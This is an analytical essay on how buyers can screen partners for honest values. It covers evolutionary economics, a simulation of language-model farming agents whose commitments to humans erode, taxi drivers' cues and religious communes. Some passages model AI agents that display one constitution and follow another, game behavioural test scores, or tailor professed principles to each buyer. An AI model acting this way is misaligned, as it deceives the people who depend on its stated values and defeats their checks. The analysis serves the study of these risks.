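Economists have considered marks that reveal a person's motives and are hard to fake. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, starts from deals that require people to commit to something they will later not want to do, such as repaying a loan that nobody can enforce. Selfish people cannot credibly make that commitment. People who blush when they lie are worse off at that moment, but they gain if others know they blush and therefore trust them. A visible conscience can thus be worth having for material reasons alone. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, describes how Frank's later book extends the argument to other emotions, including guilt, which keeps people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger, which makes them punish a cheat even at a loss.

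Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of Frank's model, explains why dishonest people survive. Investigating everyone's character takes effort, so honest people do not do it fully, and some cheats get through. The more effort this takes, the more cheats the population will contain. If everyone could recognise cheats without effort, the cheats would have to deal with one another and would die out.

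The screener in the earlier numerical example gains 10 from a deal with a real match and loses 15 on a mimic. Suppose that every candidate makes the right statement, that a share *s* of them are mimics, and that a reliable inspection costs 3 per candidate. Accepting everyone without inspection earns 10 − 25*s* per candidate, while inspecting everyone and accepting only the real matches earns 7 − 10*s*. If 10% are mimics, accepting everyone earns 7.5 and inspecting earns 6, so the screener should not inspect. If 30% are mimics, accepting everyone earns 2.5 and inspecting earns 4, so it should.

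The two are equal at 20%, and the population tends to return to that point. When mimics are rarer, screeners stop checking and mimicry becomes profitable again. When they are more common, screeners check and the mimics get nothing. Reducing the cost of inspection lowers the balance point in proportion, so at a cost of 0.75 only 5% of candidates would be mimics. But inspection cannot eliminate mimics while it has any cost, because screeners stop checking once mimics are rare enough. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* attributes to Frank the related argument that investment in scrutiny grows with the losses that cheats cause. The same reasoning suggests that investment in manipulation should grow with the gains from cheating.

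All this assumes that inspection reveals something a mimic cannot easily reproduce, such as a blush. Robson and Samuelson, whom Heller and Mohlin quote, object that evolution also shaped blushes and other such signs, and that there are many examples of mimicry among animals. Studies of taxi passengers and religious communes test how reliable people's signs of commitment are in practice. A written profile contains no involuntary signs, so reading it more carefully would help little, and a buyer has to check other sources, such as audits, accident records or former customers. An AI agent may be able to do this more cheaply than a human buyer, which in Frank's model would reduce the number of mimics.

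### When the ability to deceive also evolves

Frank's argument belongs to a wider literature on how preferences evolve. In these models, people act on their preferences, but preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. A preference for cooperation can spread if others see it and treat its holder better. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed that when people always or nearly always see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, can be stable. They took as given how visible preferences are, and therefore how hard they are to fake.

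Heller and Mohlin let both preferences and cunning evolve. Maintaining any level of cunning above the lowest reduces an individual's fitness. When two individuals meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what it is going to do. If it fails, or if the two are equally cunning, each sees the other's true preferences and responds to them.

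In this model, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stable only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is no greater than the "effective cost of deception". This is the lowest value, across all levels of cunning, of a level's cost divided by its chance of deceiving a naive partner. Cooperators punish anyone they recognise as a likely defector, so a would-be cheat gains only when its deception works. If deception succeeds with probability *q* and yields *g* each time, and the cunning it requires costs *k*, the cheat benefits on average when *qg* > *k*, which is the same as *g* > *k*/*q*.

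In the green-beard game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, defecting on a helper gains 1. Suppose a little cunning costs 0.3 and works on one naive partner in five, while greater cunning costs 0.6 and works on three in four. Their effective costs, meaning cost divided by success rate, are 1.5 and 0.8. Cooperation is not stable, because the lower effective cost is less than the 1 gained by defecting. If the greater cunning cost 0.9 instead, the lower effective cost would be 1.2 and cooperation could last.

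Where cooperation is stable in Heller and Mohlin's model, everyone has the lowest level of cunning, since nobody would do better with more, but Frank's population always contains some cheats. Frank's honest people must spend effort to find out whom they are dealing with, so they do it sparingly, whereas Heller and Mohlin's see the truth without effort unless someone works to deceive them. If deception takes too little effort, the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable state in Heller and Mohlin's model. They conjecture that the population would then cycle between times when almost everyone is naive and cooperative and times when people of differing cunning coexist and do worse.

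In Heller and Mohlin's model, stable cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on each side seeing the other's type with certainty when there is no deception. In an extension where each side sees it only with some probability below one, even without deception, cooperation is no longer stable, however much deception reduces the deceiver's payoff. No buyer sees a supplier's values with certainty, so this seriously limits what we can conclude from the model. Cooperation can still be common without being stable, as in Traulsen and Nowak's model, where cooperators never reach a stable state but can outnumber defectors over time.

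Heller and Mohlin also assume that victims learn nothing from earlier deceptions, because every deceiver tells a different story. That is a strong assumption about people, who hear a limited number of stories and tell each other about them. It may suit language models better, since they can write a new, plausible story for each buyer at almost no cost. If a story costs a mimic 0.01 and persuades one buyer in ten, each successful deception costs 0.1 on average, a tenth of the gain from defecting in the example. If the cost of writing a story stayed the same, buyers would have to see through more than 99 stories in 100 to raise the average cost above that gain of 1.

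## AI farmers that read each other's constitutions before trading

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, studies an economy of AI farming agents that come close to having green beards, because their trading partners can read the text that governs their choices. He imagines that AI agents have taken over all productive work and that people control only the agents' initial constitutions, which are short lists of principles in plain language. Agents that send more of their output to people have less left for growth, so competition favours those that send less. Chassang asks whether agents can prevent this by refusing to trade with partners whose constitutions are too selfish. A constitution also holds practical notes about seeds, but agents accept or refuse a partner for its values, above all its commitment to humans, which slows the growth of agents that keep it.

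### Planting, trading and sharing

Half the farms grow barley, the other half grow hops, and beer requires both. In each round, a farm first chooses a seed to plant. Each barley farm then meets a random hops farm, and the two read each other's constitutions. If either refuses to trade, neither makes any beer from the match. Finally, each farm decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in its own expansion. Each round, some farms close and new ones replace them. The more beer a farm invests, the more likely it is to win a new farm, which inherits its constitution. If a farm gives away half its beer and trades as often as a selfish one, it wins half as many new farms.

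Chassang compares four constitutions, all of which also tell the farm to avoid rotten seeds:

| Constitution | Beer for humans | Accepted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | At least 50% | Anyone |
| Altruistic enforcer | At least 50% | Farms that commit to returning at least 40% |
| Norm enforcer | At least 50% | Farms that commit to at least 40% and also require their own partners to be selective, by a rule like this one |
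| Pragmatic norm enforcer | At least 50% if the partner commits to sharing, otherwise 30% | The same farms as the norm enforcer if humans received more than 40% of all beer in the last round, otherwise any farm that returns something |

### Why finite rules unravel

Before running the simulation, Chassang analyses a simpler model in which the population is very large and all harvests are equal. Suppose every farm shares its beer with humans, trades only with farms that share, and requires its partners to refuse farms that don't share. Nobody checks whether a partner has this last requirement, so a farm that drops it loses no trade. If enough farms drop it, nobody still checks whether partners refuse farms that don't share, so a farm can start accepting everyone without losing trade. Once most farms accept everyone, farms that keep all their beer outgrow the rest.

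Another layer of rules would only add a step to the unravelling, because nobody checks the top layer. Chassang proves that no finite number of layers is evolutionarily stable, where a stable population is one that returns to its original state after any small invasion. A farm without the top rule always does at least as well as a farm with it, so selection never removes farms that lack the rule. But when every other farm follows all the rules, a farm without the top rule does no better than the rest, so its spread depends on chance and the unravelling could be slow.

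The norm enforcer's rule is recursive: it refuses any partner that lacks one of its own rules, including this one. There is then no top layer that a farm could drop unnoticed. Suppose that norm enforcers give away a share *s* of their beer and that mutants make up a share *ε* of the population. A norm enforcer meets its own kind with probability 1 − *ε* and invests what it keeps, so it invests (1 − *s*)(1 − *ε*) on average. A mutant can trade only with other mutants and invests at most *ε*. Norm enforcers therefore grow faster as long as

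*ε* < (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

If they give away half their beer, they can drive out any group of mutants smaller than a third of the population.

An entirely selfish population is also stable. A few farms that shared with humans would grow more slowly than their neighbours, and if they also refused selfish partners, they would have almost nobody to trade with.

### Why the recursive rule can still fail

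In a finite population where constitutions keep changing, chance will eventually move the population from one stable state to the other. The long-run outcome depends on which move is easier. With *s* at one half, selfish farms win once they exceed a third of the population, while norm enforcers starting from a selfish population must reach two thirds.

For a population of *N* farms, Chassang calculates the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over before another mutation occurs. The chance is (2 − *s*)^−(*N* − 1) for a selfish mutant among norm enforcers and ((1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*))^(*N* − 1) for a norm enforcer among selfish farms. With ten farms and *s* at one half, these chances are about 2.6% and 0.005%. The selfish takeover is 512 times as likely, so if mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population spends about 0.2% of its time as norm enforcers. The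 imbalance is greater in larger populations.

Chassang uses this result to partly explain why alignment collapsed in his simulation. The result is more useful for comparing how long the two states last than for predicting when the shorter-lived one ends. With 100 farms, the formula gives a lone selfish mutant about one chance in 270 quadrillion of taking over. If mutations were rare, norm enforcers would survive far longer than any simulation could run. A collapse within 100 rounds requires frequent changes that turn many farms selfish at about the same time, and Chassang's simulation rewrote constitutions very often.

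### What the pragmatic version changes

Norm enforcers do worst when they are in a minority, because they give beer away and refuse to trade with most others. Pragmatic enforcers wait until there are enough of them before doing either. In one of Chassang's calculations, they trade with everyone and share nothing while they make up less than 50% of the population. Between 50% and 85%, they refuse selfish partners but still share nothing. Above 85%, they gradually give more of their beer to humans, reaching half at 95%.

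With these thresholds, pragmatic enforcers never grow more slowly than selfish farms. Chassang proves that when mutations are rare, a population limited to these two types consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. The proof requires that pragmatic enforcers share nothing before they make up 1/(2 − *s*) of the population, which is two thirds if they eventually give away half. These farms therefore give humans nothing while recovering from an invasion.

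Chassang also calculated long-run outcomes for 30 farms when the possible types include altruists that accept any partner. With a mutation parameter of 0.001, farms that were not purely selfish made up 99.2% of the population on average under pragmatic enforcement and about 0.5% under ordinary or norm enforcement. At 0.1, where constitutions change more often, the pragmatic rule had a smaller advantage, with 65.7% compared with 34.9% under ordinary enforcement and 33.1% under norm enforcement.

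### A hundred farms for a hundred rounds

In Chassang's simulation, a language model made every farm's decisions. His main runs used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, with 100 farms and 100 rounds per run, and ten runs for each constitution. All farms in a run began with the same constitution, and forty farms closed each round.

After each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only that farm's latest results. The model then revised the farm's whole constitution, with instructions to keep what was there and add anything new. A constitution could hold at most ten principles of up to 50 words each. It was also the farm's only memory, so notes about which seeds grew best left less room for commitments to humans. Chassang set the rates of closure and rewriting high to speed up evolution and save money.

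He repeated the experiment with two simpler models, Qwen3-8B, which has openly available weights, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. These had more trouble interpreting a partner's constitution, so they received a summary of it instead. The figures below are the alignment share, the percentage of all beer that went to humans:

| Initial constitution | gpt-6-luna | Qwen3-8B | gpt-5-mini, first variant | gpt-5-mini, second variant |
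|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 25.2% | 22.1% | 28.5% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 27.1% | 30.2% | 26.0% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 34.4% | 42.1% | 39.9% |

The Qwen3-8B figures are also averages of ten runs, while each gpt-5-mini figure comes from a single run. The two gpt-5-mini variants differ in how often a given principle was rewritten. In the first, the rewrite could apply to any of the ten slots, including empty ones, so every principle was equally likely to be rewritten. In the second, it always applied to an existing principle, so each principle in a longer constitution was less likely to be rewritten. The initial chance per round was 12.5% for a principle in the altruist's two-line constitution and 5% for one in the pragmatic enforcer's five-line constitution.

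Pragmatic enforcement came first and simple altruism last in every column. The recursive rule's advantage over ordinary enforcement is less certain, because it disappeared in the second gpt-5-mini variant.

The amounts of beer followed a similar pattern. With Qwen3-8B, humans received 2,377 units from altruists, 3,473 from altruistic enforcers, 3,649 from norm enforcers and 4,741 from pragmatic enforcers. Chassang reports the same pattern for gpt-6-luna, with similar amounts from altruistic and norm enforcers. Refusals reduced trade only slightly among Qwen3-8B's farms: it succeeded in 86.3% of meetings in populations that began as altruists, and in 83.6% to 84.8% in the others. Pragmatic enforcement was more disruptive with gpt-5-mini. In the second variant, farms under pragmatic enforcement produced 12,448 units of beer, compared with 14,952 under ordinary enforcement, and the amount humans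 received rose and fell sharply as farms tightened and relaxed their rules.

Alignment declined under all four constitutions, to as little as about 6% in rounds 80 to 100 with gpt-6-luna. In the gpt-5-mini runs, the decline was gradual, and even late constitutions often kept some language about humans or a partial rule about sharing. Commitments became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes about growth and seeds. A trading partner that looked only for a mention of human welfare would still have found one in many of these texts.

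The simulation combines selection with constant rewriting, so it can't show how much of the decline each caused. If owners rarely changed their agents' constitutions, the population might stay aligned for longer, though selection would still work against sharing.

### The assumption that the text is true

A farm in this economy cannot lie about its principles, because its partner reads the same constitution, or a summary of it, that the model uses to decide how much beer to give away. Chassang builds on the same literature about visible preferences as Heller and Mohlin, and argues that for AI this visibility is "a design choice rather than a biological constraint".

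In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) makes the same assumption in a different setting. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the other or keeps it all. Each player's strategy is a short text, and a language model applies the dictator's text after reading the recipient's. Glass ran nine strategies against each other and themselves, with Claude Opus 4.6 making the decisions. The three best strategies shared only with some recipients. The top one, called Mirror, shared with anyone who would share with it. The strategy that always shared finished eighth, and the one that always took everything came last. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, matched more than 96% of the decisions, so the outcome did not depend much on which model read the texts.

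Glass finds a weakness like the one in Chassang's finite rules. When no selfish strategies are present, a player that shares with everyone earns as much as one that shares selectively, so nothing keeps selective players from sharing with everyone. He also finds that strategies that reward cooperation can punish each other. One of the three best strategies takes from players that are generous to takers, while another protects those players by taking from anyone who would exploit them, so each treats the other as an offender. Farms that require partners to hold the same rules could have a similar problem if two honest groups wrote different rules.

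All of this relies on the model carrying out each strategy exactly as written. Glass acknowledges that misrepresented strategies would change the mechanism, and that a real AI system might optimize for how it appears under the tests meant to reveal its strategy.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models firms that use AI to automate production, including the production of AI itself. Machines programmed to favour other machines can displace those that serve efficient production. According to the abstract, reproduced by Marginal Revolution under the same title (2023), such machines can destabilize every efficient allocation unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, and the only stable competitive outcome then reduces consumption to catastrophic levels.

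### What an impostor would earn

The model below extends Chassang's large-population model to include farms that display one constitution and follow another. Chassang does not model such farms, and the results of the extension are not his.

An impostor displays the recursive constitution, trades with anyone and gives humans nothing. Honest farms follow the constitution and give away a share *s* of their beer. At each meeting with an impostor, an honest farm detects and refuses it with probability *d*. While impostors are rare, nearly every meeting is with an honest farm. An honest farm then invests 1 − *s* on average. An impostor keeps all its beer but makes some only when it escapes detection, so it invests 1 − *d*. Impostors therefore die out only if

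*d* > *s*.

The more honest farms give up to hold a value, the more reliably they must detect impostors. Farms that give away half their beer must catch more than half of the impostors they meet, while for farms that give away a tenth, catching a little more than one in ten is enough.

Impostors do better as they become more common, because they never refuse each other. When they make up a share *u* of the population, an honest farm invests (1 − *s*)(1 − *du*) and an impostor invests 1 − *d*(1 − *u*). Honest farms grow faster only while

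*u* < (*d* − *s*)/(*d*(2 − *s*)).

This limit is the largest invasion that the population can repel:

| Chance of detection | Honest farms give away 10% | Honest farms give away 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | None |
| 60% | 44% | 11% |
| 80% | 46% | 25% |
| 100% | 47% | 33% |

With perfect detection, the limit is the same as Chassang's model gives for norm enforcers facing openly selfish mutants. With weaker detection, a population that can remove a few impostors may still lose to a larger group that arrives at once. An operator could exploit this by starting many impostor agents together.

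Without any detection, impostors spread quickly. If honest farms give away half their beer, Chassang's growth equation becomes

d*u*/d*t* = *u*(1 − *u*)/(1 + *u*),

where one unit of time is a population turnover, the time in which as many farms close as the population contains. Solving for the time between two values of *u* gives the change in ln *u* − 2 ln(1 − *u*). Going from 1% to 50% adds 3.9 from the first term and 1.4 from the second, or about 5.3 turnovers. At the simulation's replacement rate of 40 farms in 100, that would take roughly 13 rounds. Humans would by then receive a quarter of all beer instead of half, although every displayed constitution would still promise them at least half. If honest farms gave away only a tenth, impostors would need about 42 turnovers to spread as far.

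Two of the assumptions favour honest farms. First, honest farms never suspect each other. If mistaken suspicion broke up 10% of the meetings between them, an honest farm that gave away half its beer would invest 0.45 instead of 0.5, and the required detection rate would rise to 55%. Second, a refused impostor earns nothing that round. If it could earn half as much by selling elsewhere, no check could drive it out, because it would do no worse than an honest farm that gave away half, even if every honest farm refused it. Real suppliers usually have other customers, so the second assumption is probably more important.

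Suppose that safe working conditions take 5% of what a supplier could otherwise invest in growth, and that paying well above market wages takes 30%. If refused suppliers had nowhere else to sell, buyers that caught one impostor in ten could keep false claims about safety from spreading, but not false claims about pay. Buyers may still lose money while impostors are common, even if their numbers are falling.

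Pragmatic enforcement would have trouble with impostors too. If honest farms judged the population by reading constitutions, they would count impostors as fellow enforcers and keep sharing in full while the impostors outgrew them. The average share of beer sent to humans is harder to fake, and Chassang's written version of the constitution uses it. If no impostors were detected, that average would drop below the 40% threshold once they made up more than a fifth of the population. But the honest farms would then relax their trading rules and still give away half their beer whenever a partner promised in writing to share, as impostors do. To remove the impostors' advantage, the constitution would have to reduce sharing when the average fell, whatever the current partner had written.

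### Judging partners by what they have done

Chassang considers the visibility of constitutions an important limit of his model. Even if agents publish their principles, he writes, there is little guarantee that they apply them to every key decision, and whether they do is a separate empirical question. Checking all of an agent's choices against its constitution might also expose a firm's internal information and trade secrets. Still, people judge the morality of acquaintances without seeing into their minds, and he thinks available data could plausibly support some useful inferences about agents. He thinks requiring agents' constitutions to be published in broad principle would be a useful first step, and suggests that agents could make trade depend on each other's observed choices instead of their constitutions.

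The similarity scores that Kundu and colleagues gave to language models are one way to do this, since they can be computed from how each model behaves on a set of test problems. A score is useful only to the extent that behavior on the test problems predicts behavior in the deal. An agent that knew which problems counted toward the score could behave well on those and differently elsewhere.

In the farming economy, the obvious thing to observe is how much beer a farm gave away in the previous round. Suppose that these amounts are public and that honest farms accept newcomers, which have no record yet. As long as impostors are rare, an impostor can then trade only in its first round. If 40 farms in 100 are replaced each round and honest farms give away half their beer, the impostor's single harvest wins it an average of 0.4 × 1/0.5 = 0.8 new farms. That is too few to replace itself, so impostors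 die out. But if honest farms gave away more than 60% of their beer, each impostor would win more than one new farm before anyone could refuse it, and impostors would spread even though every record was accurate. Honest farms could prevent this by holding a new farm responsible for its parent's record, if they could tell which farm the parent was.

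## Signs that cost more to fake: taxi passengers and religious communes

The farms in Chassang's economy can read each other's rules or look up last season's sharing. A taxi driver deciding whether to pick up a stranger can do neither, and has only a few seconds. Communes face the same problem over a longer time, because a member who shares the meals but not the work can ruin the others. In both settings, a person's intentions are hidden. Intentions are closer to values than skills are, and most labour-market evidence is about skills.

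### Two questions about every stranger

*Trust as Type Detection* (Bacharach and Gambetta, 2001) defines trusting someone as relying on them when you would lose if they let you down and when your reliance gives them a selfish reason to do so. The property that keeps them from letting you down may be honesty, but it need not be a virtue. A taxi driver is safe enough with a passenger who is too rich or too busy to bother robbing them. People can't see such properties, so they infer them from signs such as a steady look, an accent or a club tie. They then have to ask whether the sign is genuine or whether someone who lacks the property is displaying it on purpose.

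A good record is useful only if the person claiming it is the one who earned it. Gambetta and Hamill (2005), in *Streetwise*, retell the story of a London bank manager who had £200,000 paid to a Norwegian ship owner after a single telephone call. The manager knew the owner was creditworthy, but a trainee watching asked how he knew the voice was the owner's.

Gambetta and Hamill use a version of Spence's condition, under which a sign separates genuine passengers from robbers if showing it is feasible and worthwhile for the passengers but not for the robbers, given what each stands to gain. The first half is usually easy to meet because talking to a driver takes almost no effort, so whether a sign works usually depends on the second half. A face meets that half perfectly. Most signs keep out only some robbers, and how many they must keep out depends on how common robbers are. Suppose that a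 fare is worth 1 to the driver, that an attack costs 2,000, and that every genuine passenger shows the sign. If one hailer in 1,000 is a robber, the earlier break-even formula implies that the driver breaks even with a sign that half of all robbers can copy. If one in 200 is a robber, the driver needs a sign that no more than a tenth of them can copy.

### What taxi drivers look for

Driving a taxi was dangerous in both cities that Gambetta and Hamill studied. Seventeen Belfast drivers had been killed since 1972, most of them Catholics. In New York, at least 250 drivers of livery cabs, which passengers usually order by telephone, were murdered between 1990 and May 2002. A New York driver might meet more than 7,000 new people in a year.

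In Belfast, Gambetta and Hamill interviewed 45 drivers and dispatchers over 20 weeks in 2001. They also sat in dispatch offices, rode along with drivers and talked to 40 ordinary customers, along with ten who looked threatening, ten who had run off without paying and three who had robbed drivers while posing as good customers. In New York they interviewed 63 drivers, but many were suspicious of the researchers or spoke little English, and some interviews were unusable. They took details of attacks from newspaper archives. They had considered showing drivers photographs of possible passengers, but expected the drivers to ask where the person was standing, what time it was and whether there was a football match in town. They acknowledge that interviews cannot properly test their theory. They also could not find anyone arrested for the worst attacks, so most of what they know about violent impostors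 comes from drivers and news reports.

They expected drivers to disregard a smile, a necklace with a cross or a peace slogan on a T-shirt, and to rely on signs that are easy to see but hard to produce, such as a physical disability, a familiar face or the respectable building a passenger has just left. The drivers' accounts broadly fit this. Robbers copy whatever signs they can. Experienced drivers stop only at well-lit corners, so robbers learn to wait there. A telephone booking can also be a lure. In December 2000, a bogus call led the Belfast taxi driver Trevor Kell to his death.

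When no single sign is good enough, drivers look for several that suggest the same thing, since each extra sign is one more for a robber to fake. They can also probe, by stopping and talking to the passenger before deciding. A Catholic driver in Belfast often cannot tell by looking whether a young man is Catholic or Protestant, and may need to hear something an outsider would find hard to invent. Probing takes time and brings the driver closer to a possible attacker, so drivers do it only when the first look is not enough.

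This is a problem for honest passengers who look suspicious. They may have convincing evidence, but they can't show it to a driver who has already driven past. So they use the same easily copied signs as robbers to make the driver stop. They carry a leather jacket over one arm to show that it hides no weapon, or cover a tattoo with a long sleeve. The black writer Lawrence Otis Graham bought the *Wall Street Journal* to wave at taxis. An honest supplier may likewise have to publish the same statement of principles as everyone else before any buyer will look at its accident record. The statement proves nothing, but a buyer would be wrong to count it against the supplier because it is easy to copy.

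Drivers' beliefs about signs can also be wrong, and mistaken suspicion lasts longer than mistaken trust. Some people in Northern Ireland believe that Catholics have eyes set closer together. A driver who trusts a misleading sign eventually picks up someone who exposes the mistake, but a driver who refuses people because of how they look never learns how they would have behaved. Talking to colleagues doesn't help if they all refuse the same people. An AI screener that learns only from the suppliers it accepts would have the same problem, and if many buyers used the same model, none of them would have the missing evidence.

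### Communes that ask a lot of their members

Religious groups often demand things that seem to benefit nobody, such as odd clothes, fasting or keeping away from outsiders. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argued that these demands may leave fully rational members better off. Members of a commune or congregation benefit from each other's effort, so each is tempted to contribute nothing. Effort is also harder to observe than dress or diet. Strict demands eliminate what Iannaccone calls the "seductive middle-ground" (quoted in Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches*, 2008). They put off people who would have contributed little, and they make life outside the group less rewarding for those who do join, so members put more into the group.

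Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested a related idea on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They used a commune's lifespan as a measure of cooperation, because a commune survives only if its members keep working for each other, and compared it with the number of restrictions and rituals it imposed. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not.

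A simple screening account does not easily explain the secular result, since giving up meat or private property should deter the half-committed whether or not anyone mentions God. The result is not confined to the nineteenth century either. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) compared 11 secular groups, including four American student fraternities that demand a lot of their members, and concluded that such demands do not explain trust among secular groups. One possible explanation is that demands screen out nobody if they are equally hard for everyone, as in Spence's model. A fast may be a small burden to someone who believes that God requires it and a large one to someone who does not, whereas giving up coffee for a secular commune may be about equally unpleasant for everybody. If so, counting demands measures the wrong thing, because the screening depends on how much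 harder they are for the half-committed than for the committed.

Even for religious communes, the link between demands and survival has other possible explanations. People who are already committed may agree to stricter rules, in which case the demands result from commitment rather than filter for it. A commune that failed early also had less time to accumulate rules. Among 454 modern American communes, size, age and land ownership also affected survival between 1995 and 2000, while religion had no significant direct effect.

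Demands may also create commitment in people who arrived with little. According to Everyday Sociology Blog, a strict church is hard to leave because members lose what they have invested in it. That could keep a commune together even if its demands had screened out nobody. *Does It Pay To Pray*, which reports field experiments in religious and secular kibbutzim (Israeli communal settlements), allows both that cooperative people choose to join and that ritual makes people more cooperative. Religious men, who perform most of the collective ritual in Orthodox Judaism, were more cooperative than religious women. Both sexes live in the same religious communities, so differences in who joined are unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, men who are already more cooperative may also attend more often, and men and women may differ for reasons unrelated to ritual.

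If demands work as a filter, a buyer can use them to learn something about a supplier before signing. If they instead bind people afterwards, the buyer learns nothing at the start but can still make betrayal expensive, even for a supplier who shares none of the buyer's values. For example, the buyer could ask the supplier to install equipment that is useless for serving other customers.

### Screening without a creed

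Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, looked for the filter in a laboratory, where participants shared no religion or group identity. Each member of a four-person group received ten tokens. A token put into the common account paid 0.40 to every member, or 1.60 in total, while a token that a member kept normally paid that member 1. In the version with sacrifice, participants said by how much, between 5% and 45%, they wanted this private return reduced. The experimenters grouped people with similar answers and reduced the private return in each group by its average answer, and nobody received the lost money.

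A 45% reduction lowers the owner's cost of giving a token from 0.60 to 0.15, so members have more reason to give. The reduction takes 4.5 from someone who keeps all ten tokens and nothing from someone who gives them all away.

Free riding is still profitable. If three members give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth earns 17.5 and the others earn 12 each. If the fourth also gives everything, each earns 16. Aimone and colleagues call free riders who join demanding groups "infiltrators", and their model predicts that some will join whenever the generous members give enough to make it worthwhile.

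The main sessions had 120 participants. These are the average numbers of tokens that members gave to the common account:

| | Groups with more than the minimum sacrifice | Groups with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First time, after a round without sacrifice | 3.75 | 1.34 |
| First time, with no earlier round | 4.89 | 2.50 |
| Second time | 4.75 | 1.40 |

These differences reflect both the filter and the lower cost of giving. People's choices about sacrifice are better evidence of the filter alone. Free riders, who gave nothing or almost nothing however much the others gave, were 26% of participants. Only about one in six of them asked for more than the minimum sacrifice, compared with about half of everyone else, so they made up about 10% of those who asked for more. However, Aimone and colleagues classified people by their choices in the same round. The lower cost of giving may have led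 some free riders in the demanding groups to give, which would make the filter look more effective than it was.

In supplier-screening terms, the mimicry rate was about 16%. But the filter also excluded about half of the people worth accepting, because they preferred not to sacrifice anything extra. A buyer that accepts only suppliers willing to make a pointless sacrifice could lose a similar share of good ones.

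### An honest signal can be free

An honest signal doesn't necessarily have to burden its sender, though peacocks and fasting monks can suggest that it does. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that something like this burden is necessary. His handicap principle holds that a peacock's tail is believable because it is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry. Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model seemed to confirm that honest signals require waste.

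Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest signals need not be costly to send. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it signals more. Every animal then signals its true quality, since a lower signal would earn it worse treatment. The cost of deviating from the truth keeps signals honest. Honest animals can incur close to no cost themselves, even when costs rise smoothly instead of jumping from nothing to death.

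An invented example shows the difference. A supplier with true safety level *q* claims level *s*, and buyers who believe it pay 1 for each point claimed. If making the claim takes effort that costs *s*²/(2*q*), a given claim is harder for a less safe supplier to produce. The supplier's payoff, *s* − *s*²/(2*q*), is highest at *s* = *q*, so everyone tells the truth, at a cost of *q*/2 each. If claims are instead free but a supplier pays 2 for each point of exaggeration, its payoff rises with *s* up to *q* and then falls by 1 for every further point. Everyone again tells the truth, this time at no cost. A supplier at level 8 keeps 4 under the first arrangement and 8 under the second, and the buyer learns its true level either way.

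The second arrangement works only if someone detects false claims. If buyers check one claim in ten, the penalty must exceed 10 per point. Lachmann and colleagues show that honest signallers also incur losses when receivers sometimes misjudge their signals and punish them. The researchers therefore expect signals to become more precise where receivers punish dishonesty.

According to Lachmann and colleagues, honest signals had to be wasteful in earlier models because of the cost functions those models assumed. Grafen's model used one specific formula. Another, by Charles Godfray, concerned chicks begging for food and assumed that a given cry costs every chick the same, however hungry it is. That assumption may well be realistic, since the main danger is that a predator hears the cry. In such cases, honest signals do have to be costly. So the handicap principle can hold in particular cases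 without being a general law. Researchers can't test it just by measuring the costs of honest signals. They have to alter signals experimentally and see what happens to the animals that then exaggerate.

In some sparrow species, a dark throat patch indicates how well a male fights. The patch takes almost nothing to grow, but other males attack a bird whose patch overstates its strength. A rival can test the claim at once by starting a fight, whereas a peahen cannot check a peacock's genes before she mates. Lachmann and colleagues expect signals to be costly only where interests conflict and receivers cannot verify the claim. Among people, they expect costly signals mainly in one-off encounters, for properties that nobody can check, and where a liar gains more than the likely punishment takes away.

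By this test, many values are mixed cases. A furniture maker will find out fairly soon whether a varnish supplier was candid about a faulty batch, so a free promise of candour backed by a penalty may be enough. But the furniture maker may never find out how the supplier would treat its workers in a bad year.

Penalties also have an advantage over effort. When honesty depends on the effort of producing a signal, senders keep looking for easier ways to produce it, and a few successes can make the signal worthless. Senders have no such control over a punishment that receivers impose. But Lachmann and colleagues, who describe this part of their argument as a sketch, leave open why individuals would keep punishing. Similarly, Chassang's finite rules unravel because a farm that stops enforcing them loses nothing.

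### What software need not give up

A commune's demands deter the half-committed partly because a person can't be in two places at once, so an hour spent praying can't be spent on other work. But an AI agent can attend as many meetings or fill in as many questionnaires as a screener likes while other copies of it keep trading. Its operator pays for the computing, but so does an honest operator, so asking for longer statements or more rounds of questions would mostly raise costs for everyone.

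Clusters of signs are weaker for the same reason. A robber who wants to look like a traveller has to take the trouble to get a suit, luggage and a plausible flight. But a language model can write a mission statement, a staff handbook and a modest account of past failures that all agree with each other, and can answer follow-up questions in the same voice. Probing is still useful if the answer has to come from a source the agent does not control, such as a customer or an inspector, because that is harder to fake.

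Stigma works on people because they carry it everywhere. A monk's shaved head affects how everyone he meets treats him, which is partly why it keeps out people who want to join but also keep their outside lives. An AI agent can profess one set of principles to a buyer that cares about wages and another to a buyer that cares only about price. Buyers could impose something like stigma on it only by making its commitments public and tying them to all of its dealings. A supplier that publicly refused a profitable class of customers would be giving something up, unless it planned to serve them under another name.

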